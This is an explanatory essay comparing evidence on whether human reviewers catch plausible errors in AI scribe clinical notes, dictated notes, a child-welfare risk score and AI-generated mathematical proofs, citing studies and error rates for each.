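*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated the quality of 356 drafts. They looked for four kinds of error and scored how severe each would be if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm).

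| Error | Meaning | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The physician would have included the information | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | The AI scribe made up something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrongful inclusion | Something from the conversation appears wrongly or under the wrong person's name | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | The wording or selection could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

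Most of the errors were mild. One note unnecessarily recorded a patient's ability to use a computer. A wrongful inclusion with a score of 2 listed an anxiety medication for the patient that the patient's spouse was taking. Errors with a score of 4 included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. One of the worst errors was an instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, when the patient should not have.

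Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained an error that could have done serious harm.

Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious. About 22% of hallucinations scored 4 or 5 for severity, compared with 11% of omissions. Omissions still had a slightly higher total severity score, 129 to 109, because there were so many of them. These totals are only a crude estimate of harm, since an error scored 5 may be far more than five times as bad as one scored 1.

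A physician who remembers the visit may see at once that the anxiety medication in the example above belongs to the spouse. A colleague who reads the record a year later will see nothing unusual about the prescription. The physician's review is therefore the best chance to catch the mistake, and probably the last before the patient notices it or is harmed.

Like other records of known errors, the ratings include only what the physicians noticed, because Taylor and colleagues did not compare the notes with recordings. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe early, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the researchers had asked for. They typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, by which time they had probably seen other patients. The survey asked specifically about each kind of error, a prompt that physicians don't get when they sign notes at the end of the day.

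### Why omissions are hard to see

A patient might come in about a sore knee and mention, while leaving, some recent weight loss and tiredness. The AI scribe might accurately describe the knee, the examination and the exercises the physician recommended, but leave out the weight loss and tiredness, a possible sign of cancer. If the physician only checks whether each sentence is right, the note will seem correct.

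To notice that the remark is missing from the note, the physician has to remember it unprompted. A physician who reads a false statement that the patient has diabetes can check it against memory, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. The physician must instead recall the conversation and look for each important part of it in the note, which takes much longer than reading the note. When the account of the knee is complete, this extra work seems unnecessary.

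In a similar case from Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the note left out a patient's discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physician noticed the omission, so it appears in the data with a score of 4. If another physician forgot a similar remark that the note left out, that note counts as error-free. The 18% figure for omissions is therefore probably too low, and by a wider margin than the figure for hallucinations.

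Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing notes with transcripts. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for dentistry and wider healthcare, cites figures showing that 1.47% of note sentences contained hallucinations and 3.45% of transcript sentences were omitted from the notes. Assessors classified 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

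There are about 6.5 major hallucinations per thousand note sentences and about 5.8 major omissions per thousand transcript sentences. But a transcript usually has more sentences than the note. If it is twice as long, there are about 11.5 major omissions for every 6.5 major hallucinations. Omissions could then be the larger danger, even though each one is less likely to be major.

Clinicians also leave things out of their notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI summaries omitted less than clinicians' own summaries but contained more hallucinations and unnecessary detail. They also cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems discussed aloud were missing from the record. AI scribes may therefore reduce omissions. But physicians who edit a draft can skip thinking about what belongs in the note, which they would have to do if they wrote it themselves.

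A checklist can restore some of the missing cues. O'Kane and colleagues recommend one that covers diagnosis, medication, consent and advice on when to seek further help. It works well for items that every note should contain, but it can't list unexpected details, such as a remark the patient makes while leaving. That remark is in the transcript, if the transcript still exists. Many clinics will want to delete recordings automatically to protect privacy, which also removes the best way to discover an omission later.

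### What clinicians change in the drafts

Physicians edit AI-drafted notes, and many of their edits concern clinical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 edited passages and gave each one or more subject labels.

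| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Tone and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg. Another changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Clinicians also softened claims, for example by writing "likely due to" where the draft had stated a cause as fact. After a negative blood test, one clinician changed a firm diagnosis of a muscle and skin disease to a suspected drug reaction.

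These edits suggest that clinicians repair some omissions as well as tidy the prose, because they added details that the drafts lacked. But the labels describe the subject of an edit, not its importance, so adding the date of a scan and correcting a reference to the wrong scan both count as edits about tests. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the draft or the edit was right. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, which leaves out any faulty drafts that clinicians accepted unchanged.

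In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 14.9% of 960 notes went into the record with no edits, and the typical note had 9% of its words changed. Neither figure measures how carefully physicians reviewed the notes. In the separate sample that physicians rated, 68% of the drafts raised no concern, so an unedited note may have needed no changes. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Some of that difference must be personal preference, since the same scribe is unlikely to be 36 times worse for one doctor than for another.

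*From authoring to editing*, an article on how trainee doctors should use AI scribes, points out that safety depends on the physician being competent to review the note and actually reviewing it. It argues that the published evidence addresses neither assumption, because studies have mostly measured time saved and workload. A direct test would compare both the draft and the signed note with a recording of the visit. Researchers have made a similar comparison for dictated notes.

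### Dictated notes, where review worked

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that human review cut the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. O'Kane and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of what human review can do, but physicians accounted for only a small part of the reduction.

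Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two US healthcare organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript by playing each recording repeatedly at different speeds, and compared it with the note at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

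| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 63.6% | 468 | 7,693 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 420 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 | 307 |

Of the 447 significant errors that disappeared, 427 did so during the transcriptionist's review. Physicians then removed 20 of the remaining 41, or 49%. The often-quoted fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is therefore mainly evidence that review by professional transcriptionists works, and a clinic with an AI scribe may not employ them.

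Although the physicians' contribution was smaller, it is still the best evidence in these studies that review removes significant errors at a higher rate than others. Physicians removed 49% of the significant errors and 27% of the rest, presumably because they read for medical meaning and didn't bother with a wrong "the" or "in". The 49% is a rough estimate, based on only 41 significant errors. It may also overstate how many errors physicians noticed, because they deleted information from 17% of the notes and could have removed some errors without noticing them.

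Some physicians apparently signed their notes without reading them. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank surrounded by question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians can catch even an obvious error like this only if they look at the page, which is the second assumption in *From authoring to editing*.

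Review is probably less effective for notes written by AI scribes than for dictated notes. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5 d". A language model turns a conversation into fluent medical prose, so its mistakes are less likely to stand out. A transcriptionist could also check each word of a dictated note against the recording, but a conversation has no single correct summary, so someone must judge what the note should contain.

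But dictation also produced plausible errors. The software replaced the drug Rapamune with verapamil, another drug, and turned "disagreed" into "did agree". In one case, a physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The note left out "as needed", so the patient appeared to need a dose every four hours regardless of pain. The omission got past the software, the transcriptionist and the physician.

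### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Reviewers might do better if the AI system showed how it reached its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states, using an older kind of model that interprets medical images. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, the clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that each patient's condition was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two of the patients without an AI prediction, which gave a baseline.

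*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that an ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not prevent the drop, even though they exposed the flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that responded to low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

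To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to notice what it highlighted, realise that this could not justify the diagnosis, and then disregard the prediction. The explanation helped only with the first step. Tools that link each sentence of a note to the transcript probably have the same limit.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later trial of physicians who had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases and were free to reject it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

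According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, physicians who received the faulty advice scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. This 11.6-point difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower. The training therefore did not stop the errors from misleading physicians, although their scores suggest that they did not accept every error. They were also diagnosing written cases rather than checking draft replies.

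Experience helps more than that training apparently did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

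The radiologists often followed the wrong suggestion even though they had the image in front of them. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes such over-reliance worse, though many people expect it to. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the suggestions in this experiment were only ratings.

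## Child-abuse hotline staff and wrong risk scores

A child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania provides the best evidence that people can resist wrong computer results in real work. A software fault gave its staff wrong risk scores for more than two years, and they departed from the scores more often when those were wrong. But they heard each caller's account before they saw a score, an advantage that reviewers of AI-written text often lack.

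### The tool and the fault

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family. According to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff have had a risk score to help them since August 2016, and the tool that produces it was the first of its kind in child welfare.

The tool is a statistical model, not a language model. It uses county records, such as a family's history with welfare services and the courts, to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score among the children in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also displays a flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call without an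 investigation.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault in how the tool retrieved its data. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, so the model could treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. Rerunning the model with the correct values, which were still in the records, gave the score that staff should have seen.

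A wrong risk score is a plausible error, because a score of 9 looks as normal as a score of 16. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined 10,946 calls from the tool's first 17 months. The displayed score was too low for 53% of the calls, too high for 24% and exactly right for 22%, though many of the errors were small.

### Comparing calls with the same displayed score

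Suppose two calls both show a score of 13, but one should have shown 18. Staff who relied only on the score would be equally likely to investigate either family. If they investigate the family whose score should have been 18 more often, they must be using other information.

De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison only for calls that the law did not require staff to investigate.

| What the tool displayed | What it should have displayed | Share investigated |
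|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| Flag (all flagged calls) | Usually a flag | 66% |
| Flag | No flag | 57% |

Staff who ignored the tool would produce a similar pattern, because the recalculated score reflects facts they could find for themselves. But the tool did affect their decisions. After its introduction, they still investigated about 45% of all calls, but they investigated 71% of the calls that qualified for a flag, up from 58%.

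In Fogliato and colleagues' data, 2,849 calls qualified for the flag, but staff saw it on only 891. They investigated the remaining calls at about the same rate as those 891.

Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated overscored calls about as often as correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale. The 57% in the table is also imprecise, because the later analysis found only 41 wrongly flagged calls. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these than similar calls without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. This may be because the flag misled staff, but 41 calls are too few to be sure.

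Research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found the opposite tendency among judges in Maryland. When someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence for a violent offence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but sentenced more leniently when the recommendation was too low. Perhaps people look hardest for the error they fear most, which for hotline staff is leaving a child in danger.

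### Whether staff were right to depart from the scores

The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, but it can still be wrong about the family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, cites an internal county report that gives the Allegheny model an AUC of 0.72. Roughly, if one child later has the predicted outcome and another doesn't, the model scores the first child higher 72% of the time. Agreement with the recalculated score is therefore weak evidence that a decision was right.

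The investigators' findings are better evidence. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Staff apparently had good reason to investigate many of the families whose scores were too low. But when staff overrode a high score and closed the call, nobody visited the family, so these data can't show whether closing it was a mistake.

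Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that staff could see the correct records but did not know the scores were wrong. Staff may simply have heard a worrying account and acted on it. The errors were not random either. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from the details of the case, so calls scored too low may have been more alarming than other calls with the same score.

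Cheng and Chouldechova analyzed 14,475 calls and found that, among calls with the same displayed score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low. Adjusting for the month and the supervisor reduced the gap to 16 points, and also adjusting for the allegations and the people involved reduced it to 12. The recorded allegations therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The remaining 12 points may reflect what staff found in the family's records, or details of the call that the data leave out, such as the caller's tone. After the same adjustments, staff were about 4 points less likely to investigate when the score was too high.

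De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could catch wrong scores only because they had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference between staff who had worked there before the tool and those who joined later. When the score was too low on an unflagged call, the investigation rate rose by about 14 percentage points among the earlier staff and by about 15 among full-time staff who joined later.

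The fault remained until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch. Staff can evidently compensate for wrong results one call at a time without anyone discovering that the system is broken. Regularly checking how often staff investigated low-scoring families, and what they found, might have exposed the fault sooner.

### Why the same check may fail with fluent text

Hotline staff received the score only after they had heard the caller and entered the details, and by then they could also look up the family's history. The score came with no explanation that might have changed their minds. The whole process, including the report for the supervisor, usually took 25 to 35 minutes.

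Suppose the tool had written a short assessment stating that the family had no earlier reports, that the caller had described an untidy home and that the risk was low. The false claim about earlier reports would be easier to check than an unexplained score of 7, because staff would know which record to open. But the claim would read like a summary of that record, so they might not open it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have revealed the fault, or that staff might have trusted it and stopped examining the original data. Their study could not test this because the tool gave no explanations.

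The medical experiments support the pessimistic view of human review. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, explanations that exposed a model's flaw didn't protect clinicians from its errors. In another experiment, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors planted in draft replies, even though they could read the patient's message. But the lack of persuasive text can't fully explain the hotline staff's success, because the radiologists who rated mammograms also received ratings without explanatory text and often followed the wrong ones.

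A more important difference may be that hotline staff had information the tool lacked. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI rating has to believe they read the same image better. A hotline worker who has just heard that a toddler was alone all night only has to realise that the county's old records don't include this. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the reason.

Reviewers seem to need evidence from outside the output to catch a plausible error. The physicians' results show that having this evidence available is not enough. A physician can approve a draft reply without first thinking through the patient's message. But the transcriptionists who removed most of the significant errors from dictated notes had to play the recording to do their job, and hotline staff had to take the call.

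As a remedy, the physician could write down the most worrying possible diagnosis before opening the draft. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, this might have made the advice about a stomach bug look wrong at once. However, Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments with similar measures, such as asking people for their own decision before showing them a recommendation.

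### Mistakes unlike human ones

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that existing safeguards, which developed around human error, may not suit AI. People usually make mistakes when they are tired or at the edge of their knowledge, and they often know when they are out of their depth. Language models can fail on easy and hard subjects alike, with the same confidence. In the essay's example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

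A quick check would catch the cabbage error. But if Schneier and Sanders are right, reviewers can't safely save time by checking only the difficult parts. A senior lawyer reading a junior colleague's brief might concentrate on the novel argument and skim the routine citations, but if a model wrote the brief, one of those citations could be false.

The essay includes no data, and its claim that AI errors don't cluster is too strong. In most of the articles flagged in Wiki Education's audit, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, so one bad citation was a good reason to distrust the rest. The essay is also from January 2025, and newer models' errors seem to be less visible, so an absurd mistake may now be a less useful warning.

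Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. If this removes the absurd mistakes and leaves the plausible ones, a reviewer who only reads the output could catch a smaller share of them, just as people more often miss the error in the question about the Ark when it names Moses instead of Nixon.

They also propose asking a model the same question in several ways and combining its answers. This should help when a model's mistakes vary, but not when it makes the same one every time. In Zietsman's test of AI code reviewers, for example, Claude endorsed the swapped fuel reserves in all five runs.

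Some of the essay's examples of human safeguards may be more useful for AI. Surgical teams count their instruments, and bookkeepers record each transaction twice. These checks work even when nobody finds the result suspicious. If a team started with 20 instruments and counts 19 at the end, one is missing, however normal the operation looked. Searching for every citation in a brief works the same way.

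### When overriding makes decisions worse

Making reviewers more suspicious may also lead them to overturn correct results. The residual-harm formula omits these wrongly overturned results because it includes only the errors that review fails to remove.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI results are wrong, and reviewers correct 60 of them. If they also overturn 5% of the 900 right results, they add 45 errors, leaving 85 wrong results. If they overturn 10%, they add 90 errors, leaving 130, which is worse than no review. Review breaks even when they overturn about 7% of the right results. If only 10 of 1,000 results are wrong and reviewers still correct 60% of them, the break-even rate falls to 0.6%. So as AI becomes more accurate, reviewers have to be much more careful about overruling it. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a hotline might accept many needless investigations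 to avoid missing one child in serious danger.

Some overrides are harmful. Cheng and Chouldechova describe an online experiment in which people used a risk score to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate their predictions or the score were. The participants were online workers without a judge's training or context, but Cheng and Chouldechova also describe research on real bail decisions in Kentucky, where the system recommended bonds without a cash payment for some defendants. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

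Fogliato and colleagues cite research on pricing and stock control in which overriding an automated system could lower overall performance. Store managers sometimes improved on the system when they considered factors it left out, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop.

In Allegheny County, staff reduced a disparity that the tool would have created. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that selecting the same number of calls by the tool's score alone would have sent investigators on 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. With staff deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion with updated data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. But a smaller gap doesn't show that individual decisions were right, and the gap under staff decisions was about the same size before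 the tool was introduced.

The Colorado study provides better evidence about what happened to children. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for half of the families they could look up a risk score after hearing the full allegation. The score mostly summarised the family's history and did not take the allegation into account.

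Children from families in the group with scores later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. An index of these visits was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.068).

Teams that saw the score chose different cases to investigate, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The teams didn't choose these cases by following the score, as they were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children, and they investigated no more families overall. Their notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, staff didn't have to piece together the family's history and could concentrate on what was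 new in the report.

The trial compared social workers who had a score with social workers who did not. It had no group in which the score alone decided, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers with the score would have done better than the score alone, but that estimate depends on their modelling, not on random assignment.

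## Mathematical proofs: correct-looking arguments and expert time

Unlike the individual decisions in Allegheny County, which nobody could be sure were right, a mathematical proof is either valid or not, and its reviewers are usually experts in the field. But one false step can invalidate the whole argument, and a valid proof can still answer a different question from the one intended. In 2026, several groups of mathematicians reviewed AI proofs of research problems and recorded both kinds of failure.

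### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions and conjectures. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects them on a public website and marks each as open or solved. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems still marked open in December 2025, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

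Aletheia's built-in AI checker, which reads proofs in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 answers. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts. The paper credits 18 of its authors with mathematical contributions, which gives a rough idea of the effort. Of the original 212 answers, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, which left 200.

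| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that had passed the AI checker were therefore wrong. The paper doesn't sort the flaws by how easy they were to see. But mathematicians from other fields could quickly screen out most of the bad answers, so any trained mathematician could probably have spotted many of the flaws.

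The last stage took the most work. The specialists had to check whether each correct answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it. For eight of the 13 answers, the literature already contained a solution to the problem. The number of seemingly new solutions fell from nine to five during these checks, and the team judged that none of the five would justify a research paper by itself.

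The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The figures are also from 2025, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model has since disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

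### A sound proof of the wrong question

Suppose a problem list asks whether every whole number, from some point on, is a sum of different powers of 3, 4 and 7. (The example is modelled on Erdős problem 124.) An AI system counts 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ as powers. All three equal 1, so the numbers available are:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

Brown's criterion applies to lists like this. If a list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it, then sums of its entries produce every positive whole number. For example, the numbers before 9 add up to 17, so 9 meets the condition.

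Every number N on the list is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it. The powers of 3 below N add up to at least (N − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (N − 1)/3 and the powers of 7 to at least (N − 1)/6. Because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, these sums total at least N − 1, which completes the proof.

Every step of the proof is correct. But if the person who posed the problem meant powers starting from 3¹, 4¹ and 7¹, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9 and contains no 1. Brown's criterion then doesn't apply, so the proof doesn't help with the question.

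This is a plausible error because a reviewer who checks the proof line by line will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the reviewer has to work out from the original question what its author wanted to know. The proof's shortness is only a weak warning sign, since some old problems are easy and nobody has tried them.

Something similar happened with the real problem 124. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a computer-checked proof. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a forum discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked someone to confirm that the statement was the right one "before everyone goes crazy". About three hours after the discussion began, Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation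 that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem followed from Brown's criterion.

The fault may lie in how a problem is stated rather than in the answer. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Aletheia was not given the conventions used on Bloom's site, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of the misread problems to this.

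Even a reviewer who checks the source can be misled. Aletheia correctly answered problem 75 as the website listed it, and the website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, although he had stated it correctly in two others.

### A fault that took six days to surface

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research and briefly kept the answers encrypted. They posted their solutions and comments on 13 February. OpenAI shared its model's ten attempts at midnight that night, California time.

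OpenAI initially thought that the attempt at problem 2 was probably right. By 20 February, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had convinced the company that it was wrong. The mistake was found within six days, but conditions were unusually good because many experts were reading the attempts and had a correct solution to compare them with. Someone reviewing a claimed solution to an open problem has no correct solution to compare it with.

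OpenAI still considered five of its other attempts likely correct. Aletheia also tried the ten problems, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its answers.

One of Aletheia's invalid answers, to problem 7, contains an error that *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a test of an AI proof checker, describes as "highly concealed" and fatal. The checker ran on GPT-5.4, which had difficulty stating precisely what was wrong. It could also easily object to the wrong thing, because the proof relied on an assumption that is false in general but that specialists take for granted in this problem. The researchers had to state that assumption and remove a second, dependent proof before testing whether the checker could find the real error.

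### What specialist reviewers rejected

The organisers ran a more formal test in May and June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four publicly available AI systems ten new problems with unpublished solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days and reviewed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written which. Each answer had two or three reviewers. An answer passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Seventeen passed, three needed major revisions and 19 failed.

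Nine of the 19 failures came from one system, Princeton's Momus, whose developers reported that technical faults had corrupted its runs. The editors' summaries of the other ten failures suggest three main causes.

| Main fault | Answers | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A crucial step relies on a source that doesn't support it | 6 | Knowing or reading the source |
| The text states that the proof is incomplete | 2 | Reading the answer |
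| The answer doesn't address the problem posed | 2 | Comparing the answer with the problem |

The most common fatal error was an unsupported citation, which Wiki Education also found in most of its flagged articles. In one case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. Guth's paper doesn't contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement the model had to prove. All three reviewers noticed the error.

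Another of the model's answers misused a real result in a much less visible way. The problem was to show that a certain random process can settle into at most one long-run pattern. The answer cited a result as true for every starting point, but it is true only for *almost* every starting point, meaning there may be exceptions in a set of zero probability. The proof needed the result to hold without exception. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error.

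The reviewers noticed that AI answers often proved routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing vaguely to "standard arguments". This makes random spot checks much less useful than for a legal brief with many bad citations. If one line in 200 is false, a random check of 20 lines finds it only 10% of the time. A reviewer who knows which steps are hardest can check those first.

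A theorem can be true even if a proof of it fails. One rejected answer relied on a supposed fact that isn't in the literature, but the reviewers thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it.

Some accepted answers had serious omissions. All three passing answers to problem 2 closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, but two didn't cite it, even though they reused his labels. A reviewer who didn't know Schwartz's paper could have mistaken the argument for a new one.

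The test doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed in the 17 answers they passed. One reviewer rated an answer essentially flawless but warned that its technical arguments were hard to check line by line.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. AI companies generally use a checker called Lean for these results. The author has to spell out every definition and step, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier results proved in Lean and any assumptions the author declares. Unlike software tests, an accepted proof covers every case in its statement.

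This rules out many of the errors that human reviewers find hardest to catch. Lean would not accept Guth's supposed theorem unless someone supplied a proof or explicitly declared it as an assumption. It would also reject a proof that used a result about almost every starting point where the argument needed one about every starting point.

But Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. In the example with powers of 3, 4 and 7, the formal statement has to specify whether exponents start at 0 or 1. If someone types the wrong digit, Lean will accept the short proof even though it answers a different question.

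*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with formal statements, rejected one candidate, a version of Vaught's conjecture, for a similar reason. The conjecture concerns the number of countable structures that can satisfy a given set of axioms, and this version rules out a number strictly between the smallest infinity and the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove from the usual axioms, rules out any size in that gap. Anyone who assumes the hypothesis can therefore prove this version in one line, without learning anything about the structures.

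People also have to check the definitions in Lean, and for many subjects nobody has written them yet. Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which has a $1 million prize. The conjecture is that two quantities are equal, but when he wrote in November 2025, Lean's main library defined neither. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important.

Still, a reviewer can usually read a formal statement and its definitions much faster than a long proof. Tools that check informal proofs can also check separately whether a proof addresses the assigned problem and whether its argument is correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) adds a step for the first check before its AI checker examines the argument.

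### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs.

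OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts. A reader can easily miss a minus sign where a plus belongs, but Lean would have rejected the step.

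The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this figure, too, counts only known errors. In late November, Infobae still reported only three withdrawals. That could mean most of the other proofs are sound, or that few people have read them closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

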